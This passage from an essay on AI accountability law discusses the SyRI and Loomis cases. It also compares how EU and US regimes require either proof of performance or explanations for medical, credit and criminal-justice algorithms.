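Lack of transparency was a large part of the reason. The government would not publish the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that the model was fairly simple and did not learn by itself, but gave the judges no way to verify this, so they could not tell whether the system was likely to discriminate against people with low incomes or a migrant background. They also objected to the amount of data involved and the lack of adequate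 independent review. The government did not appeal.

SyRI, like COMPAS, was opaque at least partly because its workings were kept secret. The government could have shown its model to the judges, and an independent body could have examined it in confidence, much as the CJEU later required for trade secrets. With a learned network, disclosure would not have shown the judges which facts made someone look suspicious. They might have learned more from tests of how often the network flagged innocent people in different groups. Such tests could have addressed part of the worry about discrimination, but residents still could not have contested reports they didn't know about.

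### Whether the two sides want the same thing

These rules broadly fit Lazar's reply to London. A patient and her hospital both want to find any cancer she has, so a low error rate serves them both. A lender may accept a score that turns away some reliable customers if it also keeps out enough unreliable ones. The reliable customers who are turned away gain nothing from the score's overall success, and they need a way to object.

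Both the United States and the European Union require proof of performance in some areas and reasons in others. EU law generally admits medical devices on evidence of safety and performance, while the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires explanations of credit scores. In the United States, the FDA looks for evidence of performance and does not require specific reasons for a diagnosis, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. This may be partly because device law grew out of product safety and the GDPR out of concern about personal records.

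Medicine provides exceptions on both sides. The American exemption for decision support waives FDA review when doctors can review the basis for the software's recommendations, even though doctor and patient share an aim. Some state laws require doctors to disclose their use of AI, but not to explain its outputs. Annex III of the AI Act also covers emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services. In those decisions one patient may lose out to another, so the hospital's position is closer to the lender's.

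*Loomis* is the clearest exception outside medicine. The state was deciding how long to imprison a man who had every reason to oppose its use of the score, and the court accepted a secret formula that nobody had validated locally. The EU's AI Act would treat a similar system more strictly. Annex III covers programs that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case, and some that help police assess the risk of reoffending. Developers will have to state how accurate these programs are and make their outputs interpretable, so even where the law gives most weight to reasons, they cannot replace evidence that the system works.
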